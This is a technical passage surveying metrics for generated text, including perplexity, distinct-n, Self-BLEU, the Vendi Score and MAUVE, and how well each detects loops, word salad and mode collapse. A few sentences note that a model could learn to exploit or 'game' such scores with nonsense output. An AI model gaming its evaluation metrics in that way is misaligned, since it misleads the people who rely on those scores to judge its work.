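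A low perplexity can also hide a definite error. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of 0s and 1s. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the model copies a very long string correctly and gives each correct bit a probability close to 1.
2. Change one bit in the input. An earlier theorem shows that the model's output probabilities barely change if two inputs have the same length and last symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. In a long enough string, one bit is a small enough share.
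3. The model therefore still writes the original string and gets the changed bit wrong.
4. Perplexity averages over all the bits, so this one error has less effect the longer the string is.

If the model gives the correct value of the changed bit a probability of one in a million, the error adds about 0.14 to the log perplexity of a 100-bit string, but only 0.0014 to that of a 10,000-bit string. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches 1, the best possible value.

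The proof assumes a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, with a position encoding from a class that includes the common ones. The model must always choose the most probable token and never give any token a probability below some fixed minimum. It must also be able to copy every starting portion of some infinitely long string, a demanding condition because current models have difficulty with long copying tasks. In an experiment, Veličković and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B copy strings of zeros, with or without a 1 at the end. The two log perplexities moved closer together as the strings got longer, although the results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

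They also show that a less accurate model can have better perplexity. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always assigns probability c to its chosen answer. Its log perplexity is −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c). With 90% accuracy and 99% confidence, its perplexity is 1.60. A model with 85% accuracy and 85% confidence has a lower perplexity, 1.53, because when it is wrong it still assigns 15% probability to the correct answer, compared with 1% for the first model.

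To test this in practice, they trained a transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate.

These results concern choosing between models, and most of them do not carry over to checking generated text. The proof uses the probability a model assigns to a known correct answer, but a researcher checking generated text usually has no such answer and scores the output itself. The proof also shows only that bad cases exist, not that they are common.

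Perplexity depends on the average log probability of the tokens, so one bad token has little effect on the score of a long answer. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has probability 0.1, replacing one with a false word of probability one in a million raises the perplexity only from 10 to 10.1. A loop or word salad usually affects too many tokens to be averaged away, unless it starts late. If the last 50 tokens of a 500-token answer are word salad with probability 0.001 each, and the rest have probability 0.1, the perplexity rises only from 10 to 16.

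### What perplexity still detects

Perplexity detects broken grammar. It passed the tests in which He et al. removed articles or prepositions, swapped neighbouring tokens or reordered sentences. It also penalized text that stopped too early, but only slightly.

Perplexity can also rank ordinary models reasonably well. Franca and Tong collected 300 human comparisons of 35-word excerpts from their twelve trained generators and from real text. Their published results give a Spearman correlation of 0.66 between perplexity and the human ranking of the generators. The best of their four LLM judges, a model with 550 billion parameters, reached 0.67, but the difference is not meaningful with only twelve generators. Perplexity made one large mistake: it ranked first a generator that people ranked ninth and whose outputs closely resembled one another. The LLM judge, however, ranked the list of common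 tokens last, while perplexity ranked it near the top. This is partly why Franca and Tong prefer LLM judges, and it is a good reason to prefer them when a model may have learned to exploit the score.

Many failures of perplexity come from treating lower as better. Accepting only perplexities within a range would flag both repetitive loops, which score too low, and word salad, which scores too high. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers rated 30-token continuations written by GPT-2. Average quality rose with the text's probability, peaked at a total log probability of about −58, and then fell. Over 30 tokens, that peak converts to a perplexity of about 7. Converted the same way, the paper's two repetitive examples have perplexities of about 1.6 and 2.2, two reasonable ones about 12 and 18, and a nonsensical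 one about 2,000.

Other GPT-2 experiments suggest a similar lower limit on perplexity. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) built a sampler that keeps perplexity near a chosen target. After each token, it compares the token's negative log probability with the target, then allows more or fewer candidates for the next one. They found that sentence-level repetition nearly disappeared above about 2.5 bits per token, a perplexity of about 6. Holtzman and colleagues found that loops were rare at a perplexity of 6.9 but common at 3.5.

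These limits apply only to GPT-2 scoring its own text. *Look It Up* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in machine-written text, used the much larger Gemma 4 31B to score 200-token passages written by Llama 2 7B. Without a watermark, the median perplexity was 4.2, so a lower limit of 6 would have flagged most of them. With a watermark, which pushes the model away from its most probable tokens, the median was 9.6. Limits should therefore be set using undamaged texts of similar length, scored by the same model.

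The effect of a cut-off also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the same cut-off removed almost no outputs for some prompts and nearly half for others. An upper limit on perplexity alone, such as the 148 in *Look Before You Steer*, misses loops. It would also discard many of Wang and colleagues' short but undamaged sentences if GPT-2 were the scorer.

Even a well-chosen band can fail if it is applied only to the perplexity of the whole text. If the first half of an answer is a loop whose tokens each have probability 0.9, and the second half is word salad whose tokens each have probability 0.011, the perplexity is 10, the same as for the healthy sentence. Computing perplexity separately for each run of 50 tokens, with all the earlier text still given to the scoring model, would give about 1.1 for the loop and 90 for the word salad.

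## Variety across outputs: wording and meaning

A score can detect the damage in the copied set only if it compares the outputs with one another. Some scores compare the outputs' words, and others compare their embeddings, the vectors that represent meaning. The two kinds of score often rank the variety of two sets differently.

### Comparing the wording

Pooled distinct-n is the number of different n-grams across all the outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. The copied set has 12 different words among 48, so its pooled distinct-1 is 0.25, although each copy scores 1.0 alone. Ten copies would score 0.10. The score depends on the number of outputs pooled, so only sets of the same size are comparable.

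Diversity scores also depend on which outputs are pooled. Researchers usually pool replies to many different prompts, as Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*. This exposes a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, the problem Li and colleagues had in mind. But a model with one fixed answer for each prompt would look varied, because its answers to different prompts differ. Detecting this lack of variety requires several answers to the same prompt.

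Self-BLEU comes from *Texygen* (2018), a platform for testing text generators. It builds on BLEU, a translation score that measures how much of a text's wording also occurs in a group of reference texts. For each n from 1 to N, let p_n be the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references. (An n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in a single reference.) BLEU-N is the geometric mean of p_1 to p_N, multiplied by a penalty if the text is shorter than the references. Self-BLEU takes each of k outputs in turn, uses the rest as references, and averages the results:

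Self-BLEU = (1/k) Σ_i BLEU(output i, all the other outputs)

High values mean low variety, so some papers report 1 − Self-BLEU instead. The choice of N can change how generators rank. In *Texygen*'s comparison of six generators, TextGAN was the fourth most repetitive on Self-BLEU-2 but the second on Self-BLEU-5.

The next table adds a set of four word salads. The first is the usual test text, and the other three are further shuffles of the same twelve words:

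- "the and rolls past dawn warm walked at two we bakery bought"
- "bakery two walked dawn rolls the bought we at warm past and"
- "dawn we and walked bought past two the warm bakery rolls at"

| Set | Pooled distinct-1 | Pooled distinct-2 | Self-BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied set | 12/48 = 0.25 | 11/44 = 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase set | 37/48 = 0.77 | 42/44 = 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Four word salads | 12/48 = 0.25 | 44/44 = 1.00 | 0 |

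All three scores flag the copied set, but the paraphrase set scores well. Its sentences share only one word pair, "a bakery", and no three-word sequence, so it would get perfect scores on distinct-3 and Self-BLEU-3. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Self-BLEU can miss mode collapse, and rewording is one way this could happen.

The word salads score as the most varied outputs on both metrics that use word pairs. Distinct-1 flags them only because they reuse the same twelve words. Random words from a whole dictionary would pass Distinct-1 too, and Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that such text would get a perfect Self-BLEU.

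### Comparing the embeddings

The simplest score based on meaning is mean pairwise similarity. An embedding model turns each output into a vector e, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the outputs are. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A set of k outputs has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the average over all of them:

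mean similarity = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σ_(i<j) cos(e_i, e_j)

Many papers report one minus this average and call it mean pairwise distance.

The Vendi Score estimates how many different outputs a set effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a population. For k outputs, the calculation has three steps:

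1. Fill a k × k matrix K with the similarity of every output to every other, and 1s on the diagonal.
2. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ … λ_k of K/k. They are never negative if the similarity function is a suitable one, such as the cosine, and they always add up to 1.
3. Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy: Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

The eigenvalues show how the set divides into independent directions. If all the outputs are identical, there is one direction and the score is 1. If no two outputs have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/k and the score is k. In a set of four where every pair has similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3s)/4 and the other three are (1 − s)/4. The similarities below are made up but plausible.

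| Set | Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied set | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase set | 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Four unrelated sentences | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 |

The paraphrase set, which looked almost perfectly varied on distinct-2, now counts as fewer than two different answers.

Averaging the similarities loses information that the eigenvalues keep. Suppose a set of four outputs consists of two unrelated sentences, each given twice. Two of its six pairs have similarity 1 and the other four have 0, so the average is 0.33, the same as for a set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.33. The Vendi Score is 2.0 for the first set and 3.5 for the second. Friedman and Dieng found a real case among programs that generate molecules. One program was among the most varied by average similarity but came last by Vendi Score, because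 its molecules fell into clusters that were very different from one another but contained identical or nearly identical molecules.

This weakness matters for mode collapse. If 10 of 100 answers are identical and the other 90 are unrelated, the mean similarity is only 0.009, while the Vendi Score falls from 100 to 79. The average also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a model chooses equally often among m unrelated answers, the mean distance in a large sample is about 1 − 1/m. Doubling m from 50 to 100 therefore raises the mean distance only from 0.98 to 0.99, while the Vendi Score doubles.

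*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an order q:

VS_q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The original score is the limit at q = 1. Raising q shifts weight from rare answers to common ones. For the 100 answers above, the score is 87 at q = 0.5, 79 at q = 1 and 10 at q = ∞, where only the largest eigenvalue counts. A high q therefore makes the score more sensitive to one answer that keeps recurring.

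A Vendi Score measures variety in content only if the similarities it is computed from compare content. Friedman and Dieng also computed it from overlapping n-grams, for sets of five captions of the same photograph. Captions by five different people scored 4.88 out of 5, which means their wording was almost completely dissimilar even though they described the same picture. The score also cannot distinguish variety from damage. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score high and say that researchers should report a quality score alongside the Vendi Score.

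### An early warning from dialogue

In 2019, Gupta and colleagues compared wording scores with human ratings. Several dialogue models each produced five replies to the same conversation. Crowdworkers marked which replies were appropriate, then rated how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the Spearman correlations, with Self-BLEU reversed so that a positive value means agreement.

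| Score | Correlation with human diversity ratings |
|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.02 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.13 |
| Distinct-3 | −0.13 |
| Self-BLEU-2 | −0.15 |
| Self-BLEU-4 | −0.08 |

Distinct-1 had essentially no correlation with the ratings, and the other scores correlated slightly in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the raters judged meaning while the scores measure wording, and because nonsensical replies can score well, which would let a model "game" the scores.

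Comparing the replies with several human-written ones gave better results. This method finds the model reply that best matches each human reply, then averages the match scores. A model scores well only if its replies cover the range of what people wrote. The scores correlated with the ratings at between 0.08 and 0.21, depending on how a match was measured. That is still weak, and people have to write the references. The raters agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.41), which limits how well any score could correlate with their ratings.

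### A temperature test and a content test

Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* checks whether a score changes with the variety of a set when someone has deliberately controlled that variety, instead of asking people how varied the set is. Tevet and Berant ran two such tests on three tasks: finishing a five-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word opening from a film script.

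In the temperature test, language models wrote ten responses to each prompt at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. A good diversity score should rise with temperature. In the content test, crowdworkers each wrote five responses that were as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. This gave 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low for each task.

Consider two sets of answers to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The varied set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The uniform set includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". A reader can easily tell which set is more varied, but the two have similar pooled distinct-1 scores (0.88 for the varied set and 0.80 for the uniform set) and distinct-2 scores (1.00 and 0.93).

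The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the temperature, or with the high or low label. Distinct-n is averaged over n from 1 to 5. For the Sentence-BERT score, Tevet and Berant used that embedding model to measure the similarity between pairs of texts, then averaged over the pairs. BERTScore matches the words of two texts using an embedding for each word. For the human score, ten crowdworkers rated each set.

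| Score | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: openings | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

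Distinct-n tracked changes in sampling temperature better than people did, but was much worse than people at detecting differences in content. Sentence-BERT performed better than distinct-n on the content test but worse than people. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, was not much better than distinct-n on that test, so using a neural network does not by itself make a metric sensitive to content.

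The two halves of the table are on different scales because the content label has only two values. With two equally large groups, a score without ties cannot correlate with the label above 0.87, even if it separates the groups perfectly. The human ratings of the stories, at 0.85, therefore separated them almost perfectly. Converted to AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, the content results are about 0.69 to 0.83 for distinct-n, 0.84 to 0.94 for Sentence-BERT and 0.86 to 0.99 for human ratings. Distinct-n does better than guessing but makes many mistakes on individual sets.

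Both results hold because temperature mainly changes wording. It acts on each token separately, and changing a token often leaves the meaning intact. In one story from the experiment, a man calls the authorities about a fire next door. At temperature 0.25, most of the generated endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, they included "It turned out to be a mechanic" and "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was". Distinct-n counts such garbled endings as extra variety, which helps its score track temperature.

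In the content test, the workers varied their wording in both groups, so distinct-n had little difference to detect. It still did better than chance because it is hard to change what a sentence means without changing its words. To remove the remaining difference in wording, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 more sets and chose 3,000 in which distinct-n did not correlate with the content label. Sentence-BERT still reached 0.53 to 0.73 on these, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 on the full collection. Its success evidently depended partly on wording but mostly on meaning.

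Testing a diversity score by raising the temperature therefore favours scores that measure wording. When Tevet and Berant instead varied how many of the most probable tokens the model could choose from, the correlation for distinct-n fell to 0.61 on the film openings and 0.20 on the stories.

In Tevet and Berant's pilot tests, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor quality. Tevet and Berant then had raters judge the quality of one response first and told them to ignore quality when scoring diversity. Asking people to rate the similarity of every pair, as the automatic scores do, cost three times as much as asking about the whole set, and the ratings followed the temperature less closely (0.74 against 0.81 on the Reddit replies).

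### When nonsense counts as variety

Neither test deliberately included broken text, which is what an over-steered model produces. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala did include it in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. Their task gives a model a few words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch", and asks for four sentences about everyday life that use all of them. GPT-4-turbo, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the sentences.

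The good sets were either four normal sentences or normal sentences with one or two of the four replaced by paraphrases of the others. The damaged sets contained grammatical but absurd sentences, such as one about a frisbee that throws a dog into the sky, or sentences in which a program had either swapped the nouns and pronouns or shuffled all the words. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked how often each automatic score agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. They compared good sets only with good ones and damaged sets only with damaged ones, and left out pairs with similar ratings. Guessing would agree about half the time.

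| Score | Good sets, GPT-4-turbo | Damaged sets, GPT-4-turbo | Damaged sets, Qwen | Damaged sets, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 73.5% | 27.6% | 35.3% | 39.8% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% | 79.4% | 66.6% |
| Mean embedding similarity | 72.3% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 69.6% |
| Embedding Vendi Score, q = 0.5 | 80.2% | 81.1% | 88.2% | 69.8% |

On good sets from GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU-3 did about as well as mean embedding similarity. On damaged sets, Self-BLEU-3 agreed with the judge in only 27.6% of pairs, much worse than guessing, while the embedding Vendi Score agreed in 81.1%. The average scores for GPT-4-turbo's sets suggest a reason. In this table, higher scores always mean more variety.

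| Score | Normal sentences | Three paraphrases of one sentence, one other | Absurd sentences | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Self-BLEU-3 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 − mean embedding similarity | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Embedding Vendi Score, q = 1 | 2.01 | 1.55 | 2.63 | 2.04 |

Self-BLEU rated shuffled words as far more varied than everything else, because shuffling destroys shared phrases. The embedding scores ranked absurd sentences first, and GPT-4o probably did too. It was told to look for sentences that explore different aspects of a theme, which shuffled words don't do. Ranking shuffled words first cannot fully explain Self-BLEU's lower agreement with GPT-4o, because Distinct-4 also gave them its highest average but agreed with GPT-4o in 65.9% of pairs.

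All four scores were higher for shuffled words than for normal sentences. The difference was tiny for the embedding scores (2.04 for shuffled words against 2.01 for normal sentences), so an embedding Vendi Score would barely rise if a model started producing shuffled words, and it wouldn't reveal the problem. It would rise much more if the output became absurd. An increase in any of these scores can mean that a model is more varied or that it is broken, so researchers need to measure quality as well.

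The percentages depend on how reliable the judge is. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compared GPT-4o with five trained annotators on 70 pairs, and it agreed with them 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.45. If their choices split about evenly, two annotators agreed on roughly 72% of pairs, so GPT-4o agreed with them at least as often as they agreed with each other. But all 70 pairs contained only good sets, so GPT-4o was not checked on damaged sets, where the scores differ most. Its prompt also included an instruction to take common sense into account. The 27.6% might therefore partly reflect a penalty for nonsense rather than a judgment of variety.

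GPT-4o also strongly favored whichever set came second. When the researchers first asked it to choose the more varied of two sets, it chose the second in 87% of cases, even though they had randomized the order. They therefore had it rate each set separately, and averaged five ratings per set.

Embeddings had a smaller advantage on two other tasks. When the task was to explain why a statement makes no sense, all the scores agreed with GPT-4o in 74% to 77% of pairs. When it was to describe the relation between two concepts, the embedding scores agreed with GPT-4o in 67% to 68% of pairs and the wording scores in 59% to 62%. The model outputs in both tasks were undamaged.

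### Choosing an embedding score

Most researchers who measure diversity with embeddings report the mean pairwise distance. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared it with 20 alternatives and advised against it. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which one aspect of diversity increased in five steps while the others stayed fixed. The aspects were the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, and how far apart the topics were. Mode collapse as defined here mostly affects evenness, because a collapsed model gives a few answers most of the time but still gives rare ones occasionally.

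Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph and measures its structure, had the highest Spearman correlation with the correct order, averaging 0.88 over the three aspects. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance performed well on artificial vectors, but its average correlation fell to about half on real sentences. The saturation described above may be part of the problem. If topics were completely unrelated, going from 10 topics to 50 would raise the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.98, and random variation between samples could hide a change that small.

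The choice of embedding model can matter as much as the formula. Mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of topics and their balance with MiniLM, a small and popular embedding model. It detected both reasonably well with Qwen3. With E5, a model of similar size, it detected balance well but the number of topics poorly. An embedding model trained to represent writing style could not measure variety of content at all. Su and colleagues tested large collections of single sentences, so their ranking may not hold for ten long answers to one prompt.

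Chamfer distance did well in this comparison and the previous one. It averages the distance from each output to its nearest neighbour, which makes it very sensitive to duplicates, and sometimes too sensitive. In Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's data, it averaged 0.03 for sets made of two sentences and a paraphrase of each, but 0.10 for sets with three versions of one sentence and a single different one. The second kind has less variety by design, but it scores higher because the different sentence has no close neighbour, whereas every sentence in the first kind does. A model that always gives one of two answers would look completely collapsed on this score.

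### Overlap between the scores, and text length

Reporting many scores does not help if they all measure the same thing. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* examines this overlap in its six models' summaries of 500 news articles from each of two collections. The gzip compression ratio of the pooled summaries correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other wording scores, including the type-token family. Because gzip is much faster, the paper recommends using it instead of those scores.

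Two scores added information beyond the compression ratio. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with it, and self-repetition, which records how many other outputs contain each four-word run, correlated moderately. The BERTScore version of mean pairwise similarity was also nearly independent of the compression ratio, but this was because it hardly varied. It ranged from 0.667 to 0.702 across the models on one collection and did not separate them from human writers. Because the study collected no human ratings, its results can show which scores are redundant but not which are accurate.

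Scores in the type-token family correlated strongly with length, pairwise similarity correlated moderately, and Self-BLEU correlated weakly. This is only thin evidence that Self-BLEU is the safest choice when models write at different lengths, because each summary was about a different article and the summaries had little wording in common. The two highest Self-BLEU values on the first collection were only 0.036 and 0.047, and both dropped to zero after the researchers cut the summaries to a common length. The phrases those models reused were probably near the end. Several answers to a single prompt overlap far more, so length might affect Self-BLEU more in that setting.

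Self-BLEU is also slow for large collections because, as Nguyen notes, its running time grows with the square of the number of outputs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that Self-BLEU and the other pairwise scores take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. For ten answers to a prompt, the running time is negligible. The Vendi Score is faster on large collections if the embeddings are short, because its running time then grows only in proportion to the number of outputs.

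The scores can agree well when the texts are about the same length. The same paper rescored texts that people had written alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from a later version trained to follow instructions, which averaged 375, 372 and 370 words respectively. By all five scores, including Self-BLEU and the BERTScore version, the texts written alone were the most varied and those written with the instruction-trained model were the least. The differences were small, however. The compression ratio rose only from 2.90 to 3.06, and there were no human ratings to show whether a reader would notice.

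## MAUVE and the distance from human text

Comparing a model's outputs with human writing should help separate real variety from nonsense, which also raises diversity scores, because people rarely write nonsense. MAUVE compares a whole collection of model texts with a collection of human texts, and a score of 1 means it detects no difference between them. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*MAUVE*, 2021) designed it for open-ended writing, where a prompt has many acceptable continuations.

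### From texts to a score

The calculation has six steps:

1. Turn every human text and every model text into an embedding. The default embedding model is GPT-2 large.
2. Sort all the embeddings together into clusters of nearby vectors. The default is 500 clusters.
3. Count the share of the human texts that falls in each cluster (P) and the share of the model texts (Q).
4. Mix the two sets of shares: R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
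5. For each mixture, plot a point with the coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q|R)) and exp(−c · KL(P|R)), where c is a scaling constant, usually 5.
6. Take the area under the curve through these points.

For two sets of shares, the KL divergence is

KL(P|Q) = Σ_j P_j log(P_j / Q_j)

KL divergence is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they become more different. If people write a kind of text that the model never produces, KL(P|Q) is infinite, which would make it useless for comparing models. Comparing each collection with the mixture R avoids this because R contains some of both. KL(Q|R) is large when the model often writes texts that people rarely write, such as loops. KL(P|R) is large when the model rarely writes texts that people often write, as in mode collapse.

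Suppose there are only two clusters. Human texts divide equally between them, so P = (0.5, 0.5), but 90% of the model's texts fall in the first, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). At λ = 0.5 the mixture is (0.7, 0.3), and the divergences are

KL(Q|R) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) = 0.116

KL(P|R) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) = 0.087

With c = 5, this gives the point (0.56, 0.65). As λ goes from 1 to 0, the curve runs from (0.16, 1) to (1, 0.08), and the area under it, including the flat stretch from (0, 1) to its start, is 0.67. The same calculation for other models gives these scores:

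| Model's shares of the two clusters | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.28 |
| All in a third cluster with no human texts | 0.004 |

The last row is the lowest possible score at c = 5 (exactly 1/252). In the second row, a moderate shift puts a fifth of the model's texts in the wrong cluster but lowers the score by only 0.03.

MAUVE can't score a single text, but the example shows how it would score a model that wrote the test texts. Suppose the healthy sentence belongs to the first cluster. A model that wrote nothing else, as in the copied set, would have shares of 1 and 0 and score 0.28. The paraphrase set would get the same score if all four rewordings fell in that cluster, so the score would reflect the lack of content diversity that distinct-2 misses. But if the model replaced some of its healthy sentences with the false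 sentence, and the false sentence belonged to the same cluster, the shares and the score would stay the same.

Differences between texts in the same cluster don't affect the MAUVE score. If the clusters stay fixed, a model that can produce only 500 sentences, one for each cluster, could score a perfect 1 by matching the proportions in human text. Like pooled distinct-n, MAUVE can also fail to detect a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, because researchers usually generate only one continuation for each opening.

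Chance affects the score too, because the share of texts in each cluster comes from samples. He et al. compared two sets of 1,000 human-written Wikipedia paragraphs and got 0.961 rather than 1. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) analysed this error for a close relative of the score. With k clusters and n texts, the error from grouping texts together can shrink in proportion to 1/k, but the bound on the sampling error grows roughly with √(k/n), so more clusters require more texts. Small experiments may not have enough. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier work on one way of generating private data produced too few examples for such a measure.

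### The original tests

Pillutla and colleagues first checked whether MAUVE reproduced known differences in quality. They generated 5,000 continuations of web pages with each setting of GPT-2. They also asked people to compare text from some of the settings, and converted the preferences into a score for each setting, where higher is better.

| GPT-2 size and sampling method | MAUVE | Human preference |
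|---|---|---|
| XL, most probable token each time | 0.016 | not rated |
| XL, full distribution | 0.882 | 9.0 |
| XL, nucleus sampling | 0.940 | 15.7 |
| Large, nucleus sampling | 0.936 | 12.6 |
| Medium, nucleus sampling | 0.915 | −3.4 |
| Small, nucleus sampling | 0.878 | −15.9 |

MAUVE gave the first setting, which produces loops, a score near the bottom of its range. It also ranked the four model sizes correctly under nucleus sampling. However, it scored the medium model with nucleus sampling above the XL model with full sampling, while people preferred the XL model. The four sizes' scores differ less than the human preferences do, so a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

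Pillutla and colleagues also built text to pass any check that accepts perplexities in the human range. The first 15% of each text was random tokens, and a program chose the rest so that the perplexity of the whole matched that of human writing. This text would pass the perplexity check, but its MAUVE score was 0.06.

MAUVE fell steadily for every model size as continuations got longer. This was expected, because GPT-2's long texts tend to drift off topic. Perplexity had no consistent trend for the small and large models. The Fréchet distance, which also compares collections of embeddings, wrongly showed quality improving with length.

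The human study compared continuations from eight GPT-2 settings, each combining a model size with full or nucleus sampling, and continuations written by humans. These nine sources form 36 pairs, and 214 crowdworkers gave a total of 90 ratings for each pair. Workers read an opening and two continuations of up to 256 tokens, then rated separately, on a five-point scale, which was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the automatic scores and the resulting rankings.

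| Score | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Perplexity | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.738 | 0.524 | 0.595 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |
| Repetition | −0.167 | −0.143 | −0.071 |

MAUVE did best on all three questions, but the comparison covered only eight settings. A correlation of 0.952 means that two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and a single swap would give 0.976. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison with newly generated texts and the same human ratings, the correlation for "interesting" fell from 0.810 to 0.738.

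The study also provides little evidence about how well the metrics detect broken text. Its eight settings did not include the one that produces loops, which probably explains why the repetition score was useless. The results show that MAUVE can rank working versions of GPT-2 at the system level. The evidence that MAUVE detects broken text is its low scores for the looping and adversarial outputs.

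### Why the clustering matters

MAUVE differs from older scores both in its divergence curve and in its use of clusters. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, tested which of the two explains its success. Pillutla and colleagues had presented the clusters as a practical approximation, because nobody can compute the divergence between two distributions over all possible texts. The exact relation is

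KL over texts = KL over clusters + KL within clusters

MAUVE's calculation drops the last term, which is never negative, so the cluster version can only understate the true divergence. Pimentel and colleagues found that it is a poor approximation. They used the clusters to estimate how probable each GPT-2 output was, and these estimates correlated negatively with the probabilities GPT-2 had actually assigned. Estimates from simple models that count runs of up to five words correlated strongly with those probabilities.

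The cluster-based approximation was poor, but it made the better metric. Pimentel and colleagues computed five divergences, including MAUVE's, once from the word-count models and once from the clusters, and correlated each with Pillutla and colleagues' human ratings. All five correlated better with the ratings when computed from clusters. Two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's, so the new curve was not necessary. This is consistent with later experiments by Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in which scores based on different divergences of this type correlated perfectly with one another, while the choice of embedding was crucial.

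To find out what the clusters respond to, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human-written web texts with another 2,500 that they had altered in several ways. Removing every article ("a", "an" and "the") barely changed the score, and these texts scored better than unaltered output from GPT-2 XL. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect, although most readers would find the missing articles more disturbing. Shuffling all the words in each text had a very large effect.

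Pimentel and colleagues also swapped the first halves of different texts, so that an article might begin with one story and end with another, and MAUVE detected the change. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that MAUVE's insensitivity to small surface errors may be an advantage when ranking good models, which rarely make them. It is a weakness when detecting damage, because a model that has begun to drop small words may still score well.

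### Damage at the start and at the end

He et al. used their deliberate-damage method to test three versions of MAUVE, based on embeddings from GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In paragraphs of about 256 tokens, they either replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones or shuffled those ten tokens. The table shows how much of its score each version lost.

| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
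| Random tokens at the start | 1.3% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Random tokens in the middle | 6.5% | 89.7% | 96.6% |
| Random tokens at the end | 99.4% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 4.7% | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 1.8% | 37.8% | 83.1% |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 97.9% | 75.0% | 95.7% |

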